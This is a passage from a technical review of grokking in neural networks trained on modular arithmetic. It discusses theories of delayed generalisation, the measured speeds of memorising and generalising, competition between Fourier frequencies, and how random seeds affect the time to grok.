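du/dt = g·v − λ·u

dv/dt = g·u − λ·v

Two equal parts now grow at the rate g − λ. If g = c·r, that rate reaches zero at r_c = λ/c, and the wait is proportional to 1/(r − r_c). This is the threshold formula with an exponent of 1. The efficiency theory seems to suggest that the wait grows in the same way near its critical dataset size.

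It does not fit the measurements well. To match the 3.3-fold rise in Notsawo and colleagues' curve for addition, r_c would have to be about 23%, but their transformer still generalised at 20%. The threshold would also move in proportion to weight decay, but Varma and colleagues found that the dataset size at which networks ungrok hardly depends on weight decay.

Song and Ye consider a variant in which the push is proportional to the decay, g = c_s·λ. This could happen if the training error left after memorisation is just large enough to keep the decay from shrinking the weights. The growth rate becomes (c_s − 1)·λ. If c_s depends only on the data, the threshold no longer depends on λ, and the time to generalise is inversely proportional to λ.

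Song and Ye's transformers do not follow that inverse law. Across decay strengths λ from 0.01 to 1, the time to generalise varied as λ to the power −0.51, so a tenfold weaker decay made it about 3.2 times as long instead of 10 times. A simpler network trained on subtraction gave an exponent of −0.94, and a fully normalised version of it gave −0.45. Normalisation rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size, which makes the overall size of the weights matter less. Song and Ye suggest this may explain the weaker dependence, but they have not tested the transformer without normalisation. Freezing the adjustable gains in its normalisation layers changed the time to generalise only modestly across 15 matched pairs of runs.

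### Fitting first with features the network already has

A memorising circuit need not have the same slow start, even though it also runs through several layers. One reason is that random starting weights already produce many features. These features follow no rule, but they are varied enough to tell the training pairs apart, so a network can fit its training set by learning how to combine them.

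Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, and Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, build their explanations on this difference. While the weights stay close to their starting values θ_0, the network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

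The gradient ∇f(x; θ_0) does not change during training, so it acts as a fixed list of features for each input x, and the network behaves like the kernel methods that Mohamadi and colleagues studied. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

How far the weights must move depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, which both start at 1, and its output A·(uv − 1) has to reach 1. If A is 1, each weight has to grow by 41%. If A is 100, each has to grow by only 0.5%, and the features hardly change. Large starting weights have a similar effect, because they also make the output more sensitive to small relative changes in the weights.

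Lazy training offers an answer to a question that Shah left open. He suspected that large starting weights produce grokking on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits because they slow the generalising circuit, but he did not know why they would slow it. One suggestion was that the Adam optimiser takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the size of the weights, so large weights change more slowly in relative terms. Shah found this plausible but asked why it would slow generalising more than memorising. He wondered whether both are normally so quick that nobody notices a difference until something slows them down. If lazy training is the cause, generalising is slowed more because a network can memorise with the features it already has, but needs large relative changes in its weights to form the new features that the rule depends on.

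The two papers differ on what ends the lazy phase. Kumar and colleagues found a form of grokking without any explicit penalty on complexity, as did Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. Their account might therefore explain the runs without weight decay that the efficiency theory does not cover. Lyu and colleagues proved that, in idealised models, large starting weights and a small amount of weight decay lead to a sharp transition from lazy to rich training. If shrinking weights end the lazy phase, the delay before grokking should follow the logarithmic law for the parameter norm, which depends too weakly on the number of examples to explain the steep rise in grokking time.

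Dataset size could still matter through the training error left by the old features, which drives the learning of new ones. Fixed features fit a smaller dataset more easily, so less error remains sooner and the new features should form more slowly. Song and Ye list dataset size among the factors that delay feature learning in Kumar and colleagues' account, along with the scale of the output and how well the starting features suit the task. This is consistent with grokking taking longer on less data, but deriving a law for how the time grows would also require the rate at which the remaining error shrinks.

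In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2025) selected sparse subnetworks from networks that had grokked, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and retrained the subnetworks. According to Song and Ye, these subnetworks learned with much less delay. Their weights had to be learned again, so most of the delay in the full network seems to come from finding which connections to use. However, selecting the subnetworks required a network that had already grokked, and the selection may also have changed how fast they memorised.

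A network can also form usable features before it generalises. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's small networks had such features long before they generalised, and restricted loss suggests the same order in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

### When the training signal runs out

Prieto and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the delay to numerical and gradient effects that stall learning after the network has fitted its training set. Learning can stall under cross-entropy loss because the network keeps enlarging its logits after that point, and the gradient shrinks as they grow.

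Suppose that in addition modulo 113 the right logit for a training pair is higher than each of the 112 others by a margin m. The loss on that pair is

ln(1 + 112·e^(−m))

At m = 10, the loss is about 0.005. At m = 21.4, the second term inside the logarithm is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so small that adding it to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then exactly 0, and the gradient that raises the correct logit disappears. In 64-bit arithmetic, this happens at about m = 41.5.

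Rounding can stop a run that would otherwise keep improving, especially without weight decay, which normally keeps the logits from growing so large. A large but finite margin only weakens the gradient, which delays generalisation. An experimenter could tell these causes apart by repeating a stalled run in 64-bit arithmetic. If the network then generalises, rounding had blocked it, but if it stalls at the same margin, the gradient was already too weak to drive further progress.

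In Truong's temperature experiments, shrinking the logits removed most of the delay added by a larger norm, which supports the second effect. Removing data would strengthen this effect if memorising fewer examples leads to larger logits. But a weakened gradient cannot explain why memorising is faster at first, because the gradient is still strong then. Something else must slow the generalising circuit enough that it is unfinished when the gradient fades.

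### Grokking in models with fixed features

Miller and colleagues found delayed generalisation in models much simpler than neural networks, which challenges accounts that depend on neural networks learning features. One was linear regression with four inputs: a number x, its square, its cube and sin(100x). Only x was useful. The model was trained on two examples and used the sign of its output as the predicted class.

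Miller and colleagues had to start the useful weight at 0.0005 and the other three at 0.9 to get a clear delay in generalisation. Over five random datasets, accuracy on unseen points stayed well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000. It nearly matched training accuracy by about epoch 2,000, though it did not always reach 100%. Without weight decay, the delayed improvement did not occur.

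They also used Gaussian processes, which predict the answer for a new input from the answers for similar inputs. The similarity of two inputs x_1 and x_2 was

k(x_1, x_2) = a · exp(−½·(x_1 − x_2)ᵀ Θ^(−2) (x_1 − x_2))

where Θ, the lengthscale, determines how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar, and a sets the overall scale. Training adjusted both. The models showed delayed generalisation with ordinary starting values on a simple classification task and on the parity of three bits hidden among 37 irrelevant inputs. The delay again disappeared when Miller and colleagues removed the term that penalises complexity.

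They conclude that grokking may occur in any model whose training balances error against complexity. The linear example does show that a delay can occur without the model learning new features. It has four weights and two training points, so the weights can change in at least two independent directions without changing the model's outputs on the training data. Only weight decay acts along those directions. The delay has the same source in the solvable linear models of Kim and of Xu and colleagues.

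The Gaussian processes are a less clear counterexample because their lengthscale changes during training. That changes what counts as similar, a simple form of feature learning. A delay in linear regression also does not show what causes the delay in modular addition, where Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem limits what fixed features can achieve. A linear model that already has the right input and only has to correct its weights has an easier problem than a transformer that has to learn the waves.

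Miller and colleagues also deliberately lengthened the delay by adding 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks with the prime 7. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and the gap between fitting and generalising grew roughly exponentially with the number of random bits. Each extra bit gives the network another accidental way to tell its training examples apart but doesn't help it learn the rule. Removing examples could have a related effect, since a random bit is more likely to match the answers by chance in a small sample.

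### Measuring the two speeds separately

All these explanations depend on generalising being slower than memorising. The small transformers that generalised without delay are an exception, and Song and Ye's measurements of memorising show why model size matters.

They first estimated how much a network can store. Networks trained on random answers held about 0.785 bits per parameter. They then defined f as the information in the training answers divided by the network's capacity:

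f = n·log₂(p + 2) / (0.785·P)

Here n is the number of training examples and P the number of parameters, and p + 2 counts the numbers plus the symbols for the operation and the equals sign. When they plotted the time to memorise random answers against f, networks and datasets of different sizes fell roughly on one curve:

T_mem ≈ 12.07·e^(11.11·f) epochs

Half the division table for p = 113 has 6,328 examples, or about 43,000 bits. A network with 500,000 parameters has a capacity of about 392,000 bits, so f is 0.11 and the formula gives 41 epochs for memorising. With 150,000 parameters, f is 0.37 and memorising takes about 720 epochs, about 17 times as long.

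In Song and Ye's fit, the time to generalise falls much more gently with the number of parameters P than the time to memorise does, scaling as P to the power −1.11. For p = 113, the fit gives about 45 epochs with 500,000 parameters and 170 with 150,000. The larger network takes about as long to memorise random answers as to learn the rule. The smaller one should learn the rule long before it could memorise nearly all of the training set.

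A possible reason for the exponential is interference between examples. Suppose that keeping each stored example correct rules out c of the P directions in which the weights could move. An update for a new example then keeps a fraction 1 − c/P of its squared length after each correction, and after n corrections it keeps

(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P)

If progress slows in proportion, the time to memorise grows as e^(nc/P). Setting c to 114, one less than the number of possible outputs, gives an exponent of about 13.1·f at p = 113, close to the fitted 11.1·f. Song and Ye made this comparison after seeing the data, and nobody has measured how many directions an example rules out. They also tested the opposite idea, that training needs noise to get over a barrier before it can memorise. If so, larger batches should make the curve steeper because they have less noise, but they made it flatter.

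### How far to trust the memorising curve

Song and Ye describe the curve as an empirical fit. They trained some networks on random answers for longer, with two seeds for each size, and these runs show where it fails:

| Parameters | f | Formula, epochs | Measured, epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,540,000 | 0.036 | 18 | 17 |
| 146,000 | 0.378 | 800 | 814 |
| 114,000 | 0.486 | 2,700 | 10,416 and 11,724 |
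| 99,000 | 0.559 | 6,000 | Not within 30,000 |
| 92,000 | 0.602 | 9,600 | Not within 30,000 |

The last two sizes lie outside the fitted range, which ends at f = 0.513. The network with 114,000 parameters lies inside it but took about four times as long as the formula predicts. The main runs stopped at 5,000 epochs, and the averages exclude the 1,076 of 4,400 runs that had not finished by then, so small networks look faster at memorising than they are. A separate fit to networks with f above 0.22 has a steeper exponent, 15.5.

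The way accuracy was scored has the opposite effect, and may account for some of the apparent lead of generalising in small networks. The networks used dropout, which randomly silences some internal signals during training. Song and Ye left dropout on when measuring training accuracy but switched it off when measuring accuracy on unseen examples. When they switched it off for both, networks reached the threshold on random answers between 2 and 14 times sooner, and the narrowest networks gained most. A fourfold reduction would cut the 150,000-parameter network's time from 720 epochs to 180, close to the 170 it needs to generalise.

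Random answers are also harder to fit than real ones. At 146,000 parameters and p = 113, memorising random answers took more than 800 epochs, yet all ten networks trained on the real task fitted their training set before they generalised, by as little as 3 epochs. A half-learned rule probably helped them fit the real answers, as So and colleagues inferred for their alignment task. Comparing the two speeds can show roughly where delays begin as networks grow, but delays near that point last only a few epochs, while the delays that made grokking famous lasted thousands of steps.

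Batch size also affects the memorising exponent, which fell from 17.6 to 7.2 in a separate analysis when the full training set replaced batches of 512. Much of the other evidence on grokking comes from full-batch training, so small networks in those experiments may not have the same disadvantage at memorising.

### What removing examples does to each speed

With 500,000 parameters and p = 113, cutting the training fraction from 30% to 25% shortens memorising from about 25 epochs to 22. Since memorising gets faster with less data, it cannot cause the steep rise in the time to grok. Removing data should also spread grokking to smaller networks, because they become fast enough to memorise the training set before they generalise.

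Song and Ye saw this at p = 197. When they trained on half the table, no network size they tested showed delayed generalisation in all ten seeds. At 40% of the table, networks with about 760,000 parameters or more showed it in all five seeds. That threshold fell to about 210,000 parameters at 30% and 110,000 at 25%.

We can't get such an answer from their curve for generalising, because they varied the number of examples almost entirely by changing the prime. Going from p = 97 to p = 139 doubles the number of examples. The fit predicts 15% fewer epochs to generalise, but each epoch contains nearly twice as many steps, so the number of steps rises by more than half. Removing examples from a single table may not have the same effect.

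In one small experiment, Song and Ye varied the training fraction directly, training a transformer on 30%, 50% and 70% of the division table for p = 113. They measured how fast its winning waves gained power before it generalised. The growth rate varied roughly as the training fraction to the power 4.3, making it 38 times higher at 70% than at 30%. In their simplified calculation, the rate is only directly proportional to the fraction, so the missing examples must weaken the growth in some further way, perhaps through interference between waves or the distortions that Tian describes.

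If the time to grok is inversely proportional to this rate, and the trend continues below 30%, cutting the training fraction from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by 2.2 in epochs or 1.8 in steps. That is more than Kataria's fit for perceptrons gives and less than Notsawo and colleagues' 3.3 for addition. The exponent is only a rough description, because there was one seed at each fraction and the measuring interval differed between runs. Repeating the measurement with many seeds between 20% and 30% would show whether the generalising circuit's growth slows enough to account for the whole rise in grokking time.

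## How random initialisation selects the solution

Song and Ye could identify the winning waves in their networks only after training, because different random starting weights lead to different waves. Researchers now partly understand how the starting weights determine which waves win. It is less clear whether this selection also affects how long a network takes to generalise.

### What differs between seeds

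For a prime modulus p there are (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies, because k and p − k describe the same wave. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small perceptrons on addition modulo 59, which has 29 possible frequencies. Their networks store each number as a vector of adjustable weights, called its embedding. A random embedding contains all the frequencies at roughly equal strength, but only three to five remained after training. More remained when the modulus was larger or the vectors were longer.

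Ding and colleagues also tested how many frequencies a network needs. With only one left, a trained network could no longer add. With two, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was almost zero.

Very wide networks can keep every frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden units on the full addition table modulo 23. Each unit settled on a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11. In such a network, the seed affects which unit computes which frequency, but not which frequencies the network uses.

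Networks can also differ in how they use their waves. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods. The "clock" is the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues found, which adds the angles of the two numbers. The "pizza" averages their positions on the circle instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 2 and 4, of 1 and 5, and of 7 and 11 all lie on the line through 3 and 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, so the line identifies the answer.

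The pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. For a wave with w = 2πk/p, the two methods give answer c the logits

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle and averages about 0.64 over all pairs. A pizza network therefore relies on other frequencies, each with its own circle, for pairs where the factor is close to zero. One of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks had 32.8% accuracy with a single circle and 91.4% with three, while a clock network had 100% with three.

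The architecture strongly influences which algorithm a network learns. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which simple units compute easily. But Zhong and colleagues also report that small changes to the starting weights can lead to a different algorithm on the same training set, and that some networks run several imperfect copies of these algorithms in parallel.

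Similar choices arise in other tasks. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) extended the wave-based account to groups in general, as Varma and colleagues note, with irreducible representations in place of waves. These are sets of matrices that multiply in the same way as the group's elements combine. The group S5 has seven of them, with dimensions from 1 to 6. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each hidden unit also ends up with a single frequency in a generalised form of modular addition.

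### Are some frequencies more efficient?

Varma and colleagues suspect that the seed determines which circuit a network learns, and that these circuits differ in efficiency. They suspect this because the differences between seeds in their measurements were large enough to hide the relation between weights and logits. Across all the generalising networks, a larger parameter norm did not seem to go with larger logits. The relation was visible only among runs with the same seed and dataset size but different weight decay.

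When the modulus p is prime, no single frequency can be more efficient than another. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo p only reorders the rows, columns and answers of the addition table, but it turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. Because the network receives the numbers as abstract symbols, it can reorder its weights in the same way without changing their norm. Efficiency can therefore depend only on the number of frequencies and how they combine.

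Combinations do differ. For three of Nanda and colleagues' networks, suppose that all the waves have equal weight and compare the right answer's score with that of the closest wrong answer:

| Key frequencies, p = 113 | Right answer | Closest wrong answer | Lead, as a share of the right answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.59 | 48% |
| 2, 9, 19, 31 | 4 | 2.63 | 34% |
| 40, 44, 53 | 3 | 2.45 | 18% |

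The third network would need waves with about 2.6 times the total strength to get the same lead as the first. This does not make it 2.6 times less efficient, because spreading the same strength over more frequencies can require more weights. A study by He and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of hidden units, using every frequency equally gave the right answer its largest lead over the wrong ones. If only this lead mattered, networks should keep far more than three to five frequencies. Extra frequencies may be harder to represent with short embedding vectors, which would fit Ding and colleagues' finding that networks with longer vectors keep more of them.

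### A race between frequencies

He and colleagues derived equations for the early growth of each frequency in a hidden unit, for units that square their input and train on the full table. Let a be the strength of the frequency in the unit's input weights, b its strength in the output weights, and D the misalignment between the two waves (twice the input phase minus the output phase). While the weights are small,

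da/dt ≈ 2p·a·b·cos D

db/dt ≈ p·a²·cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p·(4b − a²/b)·sin D

Each part grows faster when the other is larger, as in other circuits whose parts are useless alone. Misalignment slows this growth. At D = 60° both parts grow at half the speed they would if aligned, and beyond 90° they shrink at first. When a and b start equal, D moves towards zero under the third equation, and a stronger wave aligns sooner.

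A small head start is enough to decide such a race. If the waves are aligned and a = √2·b, the equations reduce to db/dt = 2p·b², with the solution

b(t) = b_0 / (1 − 2p·b_0·t)

Suppose one frequency starts 10% stronger than another. By the time the stronger one has grown tenfold, it is twice as strong as the other, and by the time it has grown a hundredfold, it is 11 times as strong. The weaker frequency falls behind without being suppressed. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the lead would stay at 10%.

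Weight decay turns falling behind into disappearing. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived similar equations directly from the statistics of the training set, without assuming in advance that waves are the right description. In their network each frequency has three parts, one for each input and one for the output. If the three are aligned and equally strong, their common strength x follows

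dx/dt = C·x² − λ·x

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. A frequency that starts above λ/C grows, and one that starts below it dies out.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the table, with random answers for a tenth of the training examples. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the training examples, including those with random answers, but got none of the unseen examples right. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001 it generalised, and with λ = 0.001 it failed to learn. In the networks they examined more closely, most hidden units shrank to almost nothing, and the few that grew had one dominant frequency.

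The equation for x also links the head start to time. Above the threshold, the growth takes about

t = (1/λ) · ln( x_0 / (x_0 − λ/C) )

Reducing the starting strength x_0 by 10% makes this time 17% longer if x_0 was twice the threshold, and 45% longer if it was 1.2 times the threshold. The time for a whole network should vary less than the time for a single hidden unit, because the strongest of many random starts varies less than any one of them.

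### Do frequencies suppress one another?

Ding and colleagues describe the frequencies as species competing for limited resources. The Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting populations, show how one species can drive out another. A simple version for two frequencies with strengths x and y is

dx/dt = x·(1 − x − 2y)

dy/dt = y·(1 − y − 2x)

Each frequency suppresses the other's growth more than its own. If they start at x = 0.11 and y = 0.10, x rises to 1 and y falls to 0. Swapping the starting values reverses the outcome. The two stay close together for longer when the initial gap is smaller.

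Ding and colleagues fitted a general version of these equations to the frequencies in their networks. It matched the measured growth rates almost perfectly, but it had so many adjustable coefficients that trajectories calculated from it soon became unstable. A linear equation worked better:

dx/dt = A·x + b

Here x lists the strengths of all the frequencies, A contains their effects on one another, and b is a constant push on each. The fit was still good when most entries of A were zero. Some pairs of frequencies helped each other and others competed.

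This equation describes a run well, but it cannot explain how a head start at initialisation determines the outcome. A stable linear system always converges to x = −A⁻¹b, whatever its starting values. The fitted coefficients must therefore determine the outcome, and Ding and colleagues estimated them from completed runs.

The equations of He and colleagues have no interactions between frequencies. The two accounts may apply to different stages of training. At first, the network gives nearly the same probability to every answer, so one frequency's growth hardly changes the error that drives the others. Later, a strong frequency removes part of that error, which leaves less to drive the others.

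A frequency can also grow because it makes up for another's weakness. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, each of the three main circles had a partner circle. Numbers opposite each other on the main circle were close together on its partner. The partners contributed little to the final predictions. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early to cover the main circles' weak spots, and that weight decay later pruned them. If so, a frequency's chances depend on which others are growing as well as on its own initialisation.

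### What the starting weights can predict

Ding and colleagues measured how much a frequency's initial strength in the embedding helps it survive by training 50 networks from each of ten random embeddings, varying the rest of the starting weights and the dataset. The correlation between initial strength and how often a frequency survived was 0.85. They then changed the strength of one frequency by hand. It almost always survived when it was much stronger than the others and rarely survived when it was much weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation because nothing else in the embedding changed.

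In another test, two frequencies started with most of the strength and all the others started close to zero. The stronger of the two always survived. The second survived more often when it started stronger, but sometimes the network strengthened a frequency that had started near zero. This may be partly because two frequencies are not enough for a low loss, so the network needs a third, but that doesn't explain why the second sometimes disappeared.

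A frequency's growth in the first few steps also helps to predict whether it survives. A simple classifier using this growth and the initial strength separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if only three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none survives would be right 83–90% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore little evidence that it can predict survival, unless the test used equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

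The fast-learning subnetworks that Minegishi and colleagues extracted from grokked networks also suggest that the starting weights favour certain solutions. Frequencies are easier to study because an experimenter can measure them before training starts. If a random embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are input numbers (the modulus), then for every frequency, some linear projection places the numbers on a perfect circle. Ding and colleagues' networks with frozen random embeddings reached a much lower test loss once the number of dimensions exceeded the modulus.

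None of these measurements predicts from the starting weights when a network will grok. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead forecast the time from spectral entropy measured during training. Spectral entropy is 1 when the variation in a network's last internal layer is spread evenly over all directions, and falls as the variation concentrates in a few. In ten transformers trained on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97, it fell to about 0.61 by the time the network generalised. The time left until generalisation was roughly proportional to the 1.65th power of the entropy's distance above that level.

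A forecast of when an individual network will grok has a 95% margin of about 6,000 steps either way, compared with an average time to grok of 14,360 steps. In a second set of five networks, entropy fell closely in step with the growth of waves in the representation. All five followed nearly the same path, but the slowest took 2.9 times as long as the fastest, so a network's position on the path does not explain why it is progressing slowly.

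### How much seeds change the time to grok

Published estimates of the effect of seeds look contradictory. Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* reports that, near the boundary between settings that grok and settings that do not, the time to grok typically varies by 8% between seeds, and by at most 18%. Truong and colleagues report that seeds account for about 45% of the variance in the remaining time. Varma and colleagues found that, near the critical dataset size, the seed can determine whether a network generalises at all during a very long run.

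| Source | Training data | Seeds | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kataria, perceptrons | 30–97% of the table | 5 for each of 10 settings | Median 8% |
| Truong and colleagues, transformers, main runs | 20% | 10 | About 28%, judging by the margin of error of the mean |
| Truong and colleagues, transformers, second set | 20% | 5 | 49% |
| Varma and colleagues, transformers | 12–16% | 10 for each of 20 sizes | From full generalisation to none |

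The percentages in the last column are standard deviations divided by the mean, except for the 45%, which is the share of variance that Truong and colleagues ascribe to seeds. They fitted the formula for the remaining time to measurements from all ten runs, and it explained about 54% of the variance. The unexplained share also includes any error in the formula itself. Slow runs count for more in the fit because they took measurements at regular intervals until each network grokked, so slower runs supplied more of them.

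The share of variance due to initialisation also depends on what else varies. Kataria estimates that initialisation accounts for only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of the time to grok across the whole sweep. The settings in that sweep changed the delay by a factor of about 1,000, so seeds could account for only a small share. Truong and colleagues kept the settings the same, so the remaining variation is mostly between seeds.

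A few slow runs can dominate any of these estimates. Truong and colleagues' second set of networks grokked after 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500 steps. Without the last one, the spread would be 12% instead of 49%. With five seeds per setting, Kataria could easily have missed such runs. Kataria's stated maximum of 18% also conflicts with the paper's table, which lists 68% for one fast setting in which four seeds grokked. That setting took only about 350 steps on average, so differences of a few hundred steps produce a large percentage spread.

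The amount of data could explain much of the remaining variation between seeds. Varma and colleagues argue that the seed changes the efficiency of both the generalising and memorising circuits, and therefore the critical dataset size. Their search for semi-grokking relied on this. Slightly above the typical critical size, an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one would sometimes make the two equally efficient.

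Suppose the critical fraction is 12% for one seed and 13% for another, and the time to grok is inversely proportional to how far the training fraction exceeds it. The second seed then takes 6% longer when both train on 30% of the examples, 14% longer at 20%, and twice as long at 14%. A small, constant difference between seeds would look like noise in Kataria's range and decide the outcome in Varma and colleagues' range. The studies in the table fit this pattern, but they also differ in architecture, batch size and optimiser settings. No one has measured the spread between seeds across this whole range with a single training recipe.

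### Starting weights and training examples

A random seed often sets both the starting weights and which examples the network trains on. On the full table, all frequencies are equivalent, so only the starting weights (and the order of the examples, if training uses batches) can favour one over another. Training on a random part of the table breaks that symmetry, because multiplying every number by a constant now gives a different training set, and the included examples may favour some frequencies.

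Wang and colleagues estimate how large this effect could be early in training. With the loss averaged over the examples, the average push towards the rule doesn't depend on the training fraction r. The particular examples add an error, which averages to zero over all possible training sets but persists throughout training on any one of them. When all the training answers are correct, their upper bound on the variance of this error is proportional to

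(1 − r) / r

The bound is zero when the model trains on the full table. Cutting the training fraction from 30% to 25% raises the bound by 29% and the corresponding typical error by 13%. With fewer examples, a frequency with a weaker start should therefore have a better chance of overtaking one that started stronger. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the table and did not test whether this chance changes with less data.

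Ding and colleagues' experiment does not separate the two sources either, because they kept the embedding fixed but varied both the other starting weights and the dataset. Either could explain why a frequency with a strong start sometimes disappeared. He and colleagues' main theory avoids the problem by training on the full table, where grokking cannot occur because no examples are left to test on. When they trained on 75% of the table instead, all the frequencies in a unit grew at different speeds during memorisation, and weight decay later pruned the weaker ones. Which frequencies survive may therefore be largely decided before test accuracy improves.

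Even if some frequencies lead because of their head start, more efficient ones could later replace them. This would happen in Varma and colleagues' explanation of semi-grokking plateaus, where a more efficient circuit eventually takes over. Reducing the training data could then change the odds in a second way. Near the critical dataset size, only the most efficient combinations of frequencies can displace the memorising circuit, so if the head start favours an inefficient combination, the network might not generalise until another develops.

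That would connect the choice of solution to the steep rise in the time to grok, but none of these experiments recorded the starting strengths, the surviving frequencies, their efficiency and the time to grok all in the same networks. Without those measurements, we can't tell whether a seed is slow because of a weak start, an inefficient set of frequencies or an unhelpful sample of the table.
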